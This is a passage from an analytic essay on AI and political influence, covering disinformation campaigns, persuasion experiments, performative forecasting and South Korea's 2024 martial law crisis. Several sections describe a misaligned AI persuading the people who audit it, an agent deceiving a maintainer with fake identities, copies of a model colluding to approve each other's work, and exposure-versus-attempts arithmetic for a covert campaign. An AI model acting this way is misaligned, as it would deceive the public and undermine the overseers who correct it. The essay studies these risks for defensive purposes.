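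Foreign campaigns had the same trouble. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from each other. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts to publish over 150,000 posts, and more than 1,000 automated accounts to promote them. American intelligence agencies found that foreign efforts to sway voters appeared minimal overall.

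KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how one Russian group found an audience. In October, an account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate, and fifteen automated accounts shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, which had about 857,000 views within a day of its release.

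AI probably helped make the videos by putting other faces on real actors. But the audience came from the three large accounts, at least one of which had advertised for paid partnerships. Whoever was behind the videos needed someone the public already followed, as did the hackers who stole the emails in 2016. A misaligned AI would presumably need such people too, and anyone it paid could tell others about the payment.

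Even 857,000 views may have changed few votes, since the total includes views from abroad and from people who had already decided. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks such campaigns, told KPBS that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that a campaign can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the research firm Alethea, thinks the last posts before an election are meant mainly to make people angry or afraid, and so to influence whether they vote.

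### What a quiet election can hide

The experts CNA interviewed attributed the lack of a visible effect to foreign campaigns that struggled to find an audience and to voters' discontent with the Republicans. They also warned against concluding that nothing happened. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, pointed out that somebody may have quietly stopped some attempts and that others may come to light much later. Targets also have reasons not to disclose them.

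Researchers probably find mostly the clumsy campaigns. Suppose there are 100 clumsy campaigns, which all fail, and 20 skilful ones, which all succeed. If researchers detect 90 of the clumsy ones and 2 of the skilful ones, they will report that about 2% of campaigns succeed, when the true figure is about 17%.

The election result puts some limit on how large an undetected effect could have been. Most of the AI advertisements, and the Russian videos aimed at Democratic candidates, were meant to help Republicans, who did worse in the national House vote than the polls had suggested. If this material had won Republicans many votes, the polls must have overstated their support by even more than the result shows. A shift of half a point is still quite possible, and would have been enough to decide a few close races, but neither the polls nor the result could reveal it.

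Distrust may turn out to be a larger effect than persuasion, and an operation that persuades nobody could still succeed by spreading it. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that the slow loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn of a fake campaign start to doubt genuine ones.

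Early evidence from the midterms doesn't show such a loss of trust. The Los Angeles Times reported a few weeks later that trust in elections had rebounded and that two-thirds of Americans considered the vote free and fair. One survey can't rule out the gradual erosion that Saifuddin describes. But the theory holds that attackers benefit whether they succeed or are exposed, which makes it hard to test unless its supporters predict how far trust will fall and by when.

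The United States is also unusually well monitored, with several companies and universities looking for fake accounts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* discusses Mali, where competing groups spread information and few gatekeepers check it, and Ethiopia, where online influence can be part of a state's own political strategy. Language models are trained on much less text in many African languages, which may make their propaganda less convincing but also harder for moderators' software to catch. AI propaganda may succeed first in places like these, and English-speaking researchers would probably be slow to hear of it.

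### Influence over institutions

Almost nothing is known about how well AI can change what an institution does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one small case in August 2026. An AI agent had used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project, the person who decides which changes the project accepts, but the maintainer refused.

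The agent made one actor look like several people, as a swarm does on a larger scale. The case shows that an AI agent may try to influence a decision by deceiving the person responsible for it. We can't infer from one attempt how often that would work, because even if one maintainer in twenty gave in to such pressure, the first attempt would fail 95% of the time. A ministry also differs greatly from a software project with one person in charge, because an official who receives a strange request can ask a colleague or a lawyer.

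Success inside an institution would also be hard to recognise. When a government drops a regulation, lobbyists, voters, rival parties and the minister's own doubts may all have contributed. If a lobbyist had an AI write his briefing paper, people outside his office might not know, and even he couldn't say whether the minister would have dropped the regulation anyway. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no influence of this kind.

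Researchers designed the persuasion experiments with voters in mind, but the results may also apply to small committees. In *AI 2027*, a fictional committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect AI. If it had started out 6–4 against, with two of the six opponents at 40 on a 100-point scale of support, a shift of 13 points would have taken both past 50 and reversed the decision. An effect that hardly matters in a landslide election could decide a vote among ten people. It also wouldn't need to last for months, because the vote might take place that afternoon.

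An AI would also have much less trouble reaching its overseers than reaching voters. Participants in the experiments were paid, so the results are a poor guide to how many voters would listen to an AI, but the engineers and safety researchers who oversee one read what it writes as part of their job. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could try to persuade the people who audit it.

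Such people should be harder to persuade than the participants were. They know more about the subject, and AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among well-informed participants, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. They can also take a day to check 37 claims, ask a colleague, or look at test results that don't depend on the AI's word. But a busy auditor may use another AI to do the checking, and the participants' failure to notice false claims suggests that auditors couldn't rely much on sensing when they're being deceived.

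Researchers could test this directly by giving a panel of professionals a decision with real consequences, having an AI argue for the wrong option, and letting the panel check the AI's claims and talk among themselves. They would record the panel's decision rather than each member's rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

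## What happens when the targets notice and adapt?

People can react to forecasts about themselves, which makes them hard to predict in a way that the weather is not. A prime minister who reads that her coalition will probably collapse, for example, can offer its smallest party another ministry. People also respond to attempts to manipulate them, if they notice. A panel of professionals that caught an AI arguing for the wrong option would trust it less the next time.

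### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people may react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. Two papers from 1954 showed that this was too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with market prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election polls.

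Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some of her supporters stay home when they think she is safe, so she loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because she will then get 55%. But if he publishes 56.7%, she will get 56.7%.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes this relationship as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is the outcome. A correct public forecast is a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. At least one exists if R is bounded and continuous, where "continuous" means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose the pollster raises his forecast from 0% to 100%. The outcome can't be below the forecast at 0% or above it at 100%, so if the outcome changes without jumping, the two must be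 equal at some point.

Political decisions often change abruptly. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of falling, but will make concessions if a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 50%, and the concessions would cut it to 20%. Any forecast up to 50% is too low, and any higher forecast is too high. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a related problem in a model of a whole economy, where a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

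In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gets round this problem by letting the forecaster choose her forecast at random. If she switches at random between 50% and 51%, such governments will fall about half the time, so she will be right on average. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn such forecasts however people react to them. He also shows that such forecasts can be worthless, because they may match the outcomes on average but explain none of the variation. A forecaster who always says "about 50%" gives nobody a reason to prepare for one government's fall rather than another's.

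Even when a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it, because in Grunberg and Modigliani's model she has to know R, including how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera shows that this matters more in some groups than in others. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like customers who withdraw their money because they expect a run on the bank. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it, and her main problem is credibility. The officers in Singh's study of coups are trackers, which is why a false announcement of victory can produce a real one.

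Voters may react to forecasts less than they do in these models. *Are polls probabilities self fulfilling prophecies* describes an experiment in which participants learned either how many others supported a policy or how likely it was to pass. The level of support affected their own attitudes, but the probability did not.

### A forecaster with a reason to push

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same problem in machine learning, where developers regularly retrain a model on new data. If people act on the model's predictions, the new data partly reflect the model itself. Retraining stops changing the model once it reaches a *stable point*:

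θ_PS = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ measures its error, and D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes when people act on a model with those settings. At a stable point, no other settings would better predict the outcomes the model has helped produce.

Their example is a biased coin, but it applies equally well to a government facing a confidence vote. Let the forecast of defeat be 0.5 + θ and the true probability 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ reflects the facts and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the result. Suppose μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25, because a forecast of defeat encourages some members to desert. Without a forecast, the chance of defeat is 70%. Publishing 70% raises it to 75%, and publishing 75% raises it to 76.25%. If each new probability is published in turn, the forecast settles at 76.7%, where θ = μ/(1 − ε).

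However, the expected Brier score is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), a forecast of 90%, which raises the true chance of defeat to 80%. The score is then 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. The forecast is ten points too high, but it makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the score by more than the exaggeration raises it. The rule that honest forecasts earn the best Brier score therefore fails when a forecast affects the outcome. An AI rewarded only for accuracy would have a reason to push events towards certainty, even if nobody had asked it to influence anything.

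Retraining reliably reaches a stable point only under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model has a small effect on outcomes. It would never reach one in the case of the government that makes concessions when the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 80% would lead to a true chance of 20%, a forecast of 20% would lead back to 80%, and so on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that retrain more slowly to avoid large jumps. But all such methods need many rounds of data, which are easier to collect for a bank that can observe thousands of borrowers than for a forecaster studying a particular coalition, which may collapse only once.

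### Secrecy and the cost of exposure

An AI trying to exploit a coalition would keep its forecast secret. If it tells nobody that the smallest party is about to leave, the forecast can't change what the party does, and only the ordinary difficulties of prediction remain.

Secrecy protects the forecast only until the AI acts on it. When a wavering member of parliament receives an offer, she and anyone she confides in learn that somebody thinks she can be won over. The prime minister may then make her a better offer. A causal forecast has to include such reactions, which may depend on whether people discover who is behind the action. Colleagues who would abandon a minister over a journalist's story might defend him if they learned that an AI had planted it.

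The risk of discovery also limits how often an actor can try. Suppose each attempt to exploit a political failure has a 3% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 30% chance of exposing the actor, which ends the campaign. An attempt then has three possible results: success (3%), exposure (0.97 × 0.3, or 29.1%), or a failure that nobody notices (67.9%), after which the actor tries again. Only the first two end the campaign, so its total chance of success is

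0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.3) ≈ 9%

If it were never exposed, the actor would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 76 attempts and would eventually succeed if it kept trying. The table shows the cases in between.

| Chance that a failure exposes the actor | Chance that the campaign succeeds | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33 |
| 1% | 76% | 25 |
| 10% | 24% | 8 |
| 30% | 9% | 3 |
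| 60% | 5% | 2 |
| 100% | 3% | 1 |

Defenders therefore gain most from the first improvements in detection. Raising the chance of exposure from 1% to 10% reduces the actor's chance of success by 52 percentage points, while raising it from 60% to 100% reduces the chance of success by only two. Defenders can also investigate an attempt after it fails, without having to stop it under way, provided that someone reports it. If an official turns down a strange offer and tells nobody, the actor can approach the next official.

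The calculation assumes that exposure ends the campaign. This is much more realistic for a misaligned AI that its developers can shut down than for a government. The CIA, for example, kept plotting against Castro long after he knew it was his enemy. The assumption may also fail for an AI with many copies. Ten independent campaigns, each with a 9% chance of success, have a better than 60% chance of producing at least one success. To prevent this, companies and governments would have to share what they learn, so that exposing one campaign helps to expose the others.

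### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, had less than three hours to respond when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Yoon was unpopular, and the opposition-controlled Assembly was blocking his budget. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in an emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. To keep martial law in place, Yoon had to prevent 151 members from meeting and voting.

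The times below come from Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, and Rising and Kim's *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television, for the first time since 1980 |
| 10:40 p.m. | The opposition calls an emergency session, and the leader of Yoon's own party joins the call to end martial law |
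| About 11 p.m. | Police block the Assembly's main gates |
| 11:28 p.m. | The army announces the suspension of political activity and controls on the media |
| 11:40 p.m. | Military helicopters start landing behind the building |
| About midnight | More than 150 members have reached the Assembly |
| About 1 a.m. | Members vote 190–0 to end martial law |
| About 2 a.m. | The last troops leave the compound |
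| About 4:30 a.m. | The government lifts martial law |

Members, including the 67-year-old Speaker, climbed walls and fences to get past police, who numbered about 1,900 according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey for nearly 23 minutes and asked citizens to come and help members get in. Crowds gathered, and some people surrounded an armoured vehicle. Staff inside the building barricaded the main entrance.

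Soldiers broke windows to enter the building. Yoon had ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside", according to the Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). The commanders did not carry out the order. Some of the troops he sent to the election commission reportedly drove slowly and stopped at rest areas because they doubted their orders were legal.

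The court concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, also credits opposition members' speed and the support of some members of Yoon's party. The court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 he received a life sentence for insurrection.

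Singh's account of coups explains part of this. Within 20 minutes, the leaders of both main parties had publicly opposed the president, which gave officers reason to doubt he would win. But some soldiers also seem to have cared whether their orders were lawful, a reason the Ghanaian officers in Singh's study rarely gave.

### The warning few people believed

Almost no one saw martial law coming, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* (2024). One opposition lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, warned of it in August 2024, but President Yoon's office called the allegations "groundless and politically motivated" (The Korea Times, 2024). The Quincy Institute's *South Koreans Know What Dictatorship Looks Like* reports that even Yoon's most ardent critics were sceptical.

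That September, the political scientist Kang gave reasons to doubt the rumors in a newspaper column, *Wild, wild rumors on declaring martial law*. The army had stayed out of politics for nearly four decades, and in 1987 even a military ruler hadn't been able to use it against protesters. Kang was in effect relying on a base rate, and one surprise doesn't show that this was unreasonable. He was wrong about the president but largely right about the soldiers. Yoon's incoming defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had asked at his confirmation hearing whether the military would even obey a martial law order, three months before he helped to give one.

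Kim Min-seok's success is also weak evidence of skill. In The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024), he predicted two days after the first declaration that Yoon would try again, and Yoon didn't. A 100% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets the worst possible Brier score.

If Yoon had abandoned his plan because of the August warning, people today would think Kang's column was wise and Kim was foolish. Any warning system has this problem, because warnings that prevent an event will often seem to have been false alarms.

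### Defenders who also have AI

An AI forecaster with a good public record might have been harder to dismiss than an opposition politician. If a forecast costs $5, checking every week whether each of 200 governments is about to seize emergency powers would cost about $52,000 a year. The newest systems can also write their own questions, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. They might therefore examine a possibility that most experts consider too absurd to discuss. The same article reports that Mantic, a forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government.

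In this case, though, much of the best evidence was secret. Yoon had discussed martial law with his defence minister and others about ten times since March 2024, and a system that used only the news might well have reached the same conclusion as Kang. Even an excellent system might have raised its estimate of the chance of martial law only from 1% to 5%, and 19 out of 20 such warnings would be false alarms. Such warnings are still useful if the response takes little effort or money. For example, members of a parliament can agree in advance where to meet and how to reach each other.

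Defenders can also use AI to look for fake accounts, but when fakes are rare, many of the accounts it flags can be real. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If one account in ten is fake, which is roughly what Cyabra found in its study of the midterms, 83% of the flagged accounts will be fake. If only one in a hundred is fake, that share drops to 31%. An AI swarm that varied its posts would be harder to catch, but investigators don't need to find every persona if one leads them to the others.

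Defenders can also close a known weakness without predicting when an attack will come. South Korea's constitution already let a simple majority of parliament end martial law, so nobody had to foresee that Yoon would declare it. Other parliaments could let members vote from elsewhere when someone blocks the building, or agree to postpone a vote if a shocking recording appears the night before. AI could help by searching laws and procedures for gaps. Defenders need only the first of the five steps, finding a weakness, whereas an attacker needs all five. But the attacker may have found the same gaps and can choose which one to use.

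### Why defenders may still lose

Defensive measures need approval from the institutions whose failures they are meant to prevent. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster preparedness earned the president's party no measurable votes. A leader who hopes to use a loophole will also oppose closing it. An attacker can act without anyone's approval, but a parliament may take two years to change its rules, by which time the AI systems it was worried about will be obsolete. This objection is weaker when the necessary rules are already in force. The Assembly didn't have to pass a new law that night, and its members voted within three hours.

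Access to the best systems may also be unequal. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, said in The Straits Times that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better ones. He also said that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. An unreleased model inside an AI company could be a more serious problem than forecasting systems, since the bot that won the Metaculus Cup was cheap to build. A misaligned unreleased model might be more capable than anything its opponents could use against it. Barak and Edelman's point that humans will have AI help too is less reassuring if that help is a generation behind.

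Targets might also rely for help on the same AI system they need to check. Suppose a ministry has two AI systems check a report, and each misses 30% of false claims. Both will miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but they may miss the same 30% if they are copies of the same model. Worse still, a misaligned model could deliberately approve what another copy had written. Using systems from different developers reduces this risk, but those systems may share training data and therefore blind spots.

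South Korea's defenders had sources of information that the president didn't control. Members of the Assembly could phone each other and see the soldiers, and citizens could watch Lee's livestream. If they had all relied on one AI system for news and legal advice, whoever controlled it could have told them that the vote had already failed. Plotters use a hacked adviser in a similar way in Forethought's coup report. If the president could have sent machines instead of soldiers, the defenders would also have lost the benefit of the soldiers' hesitation.
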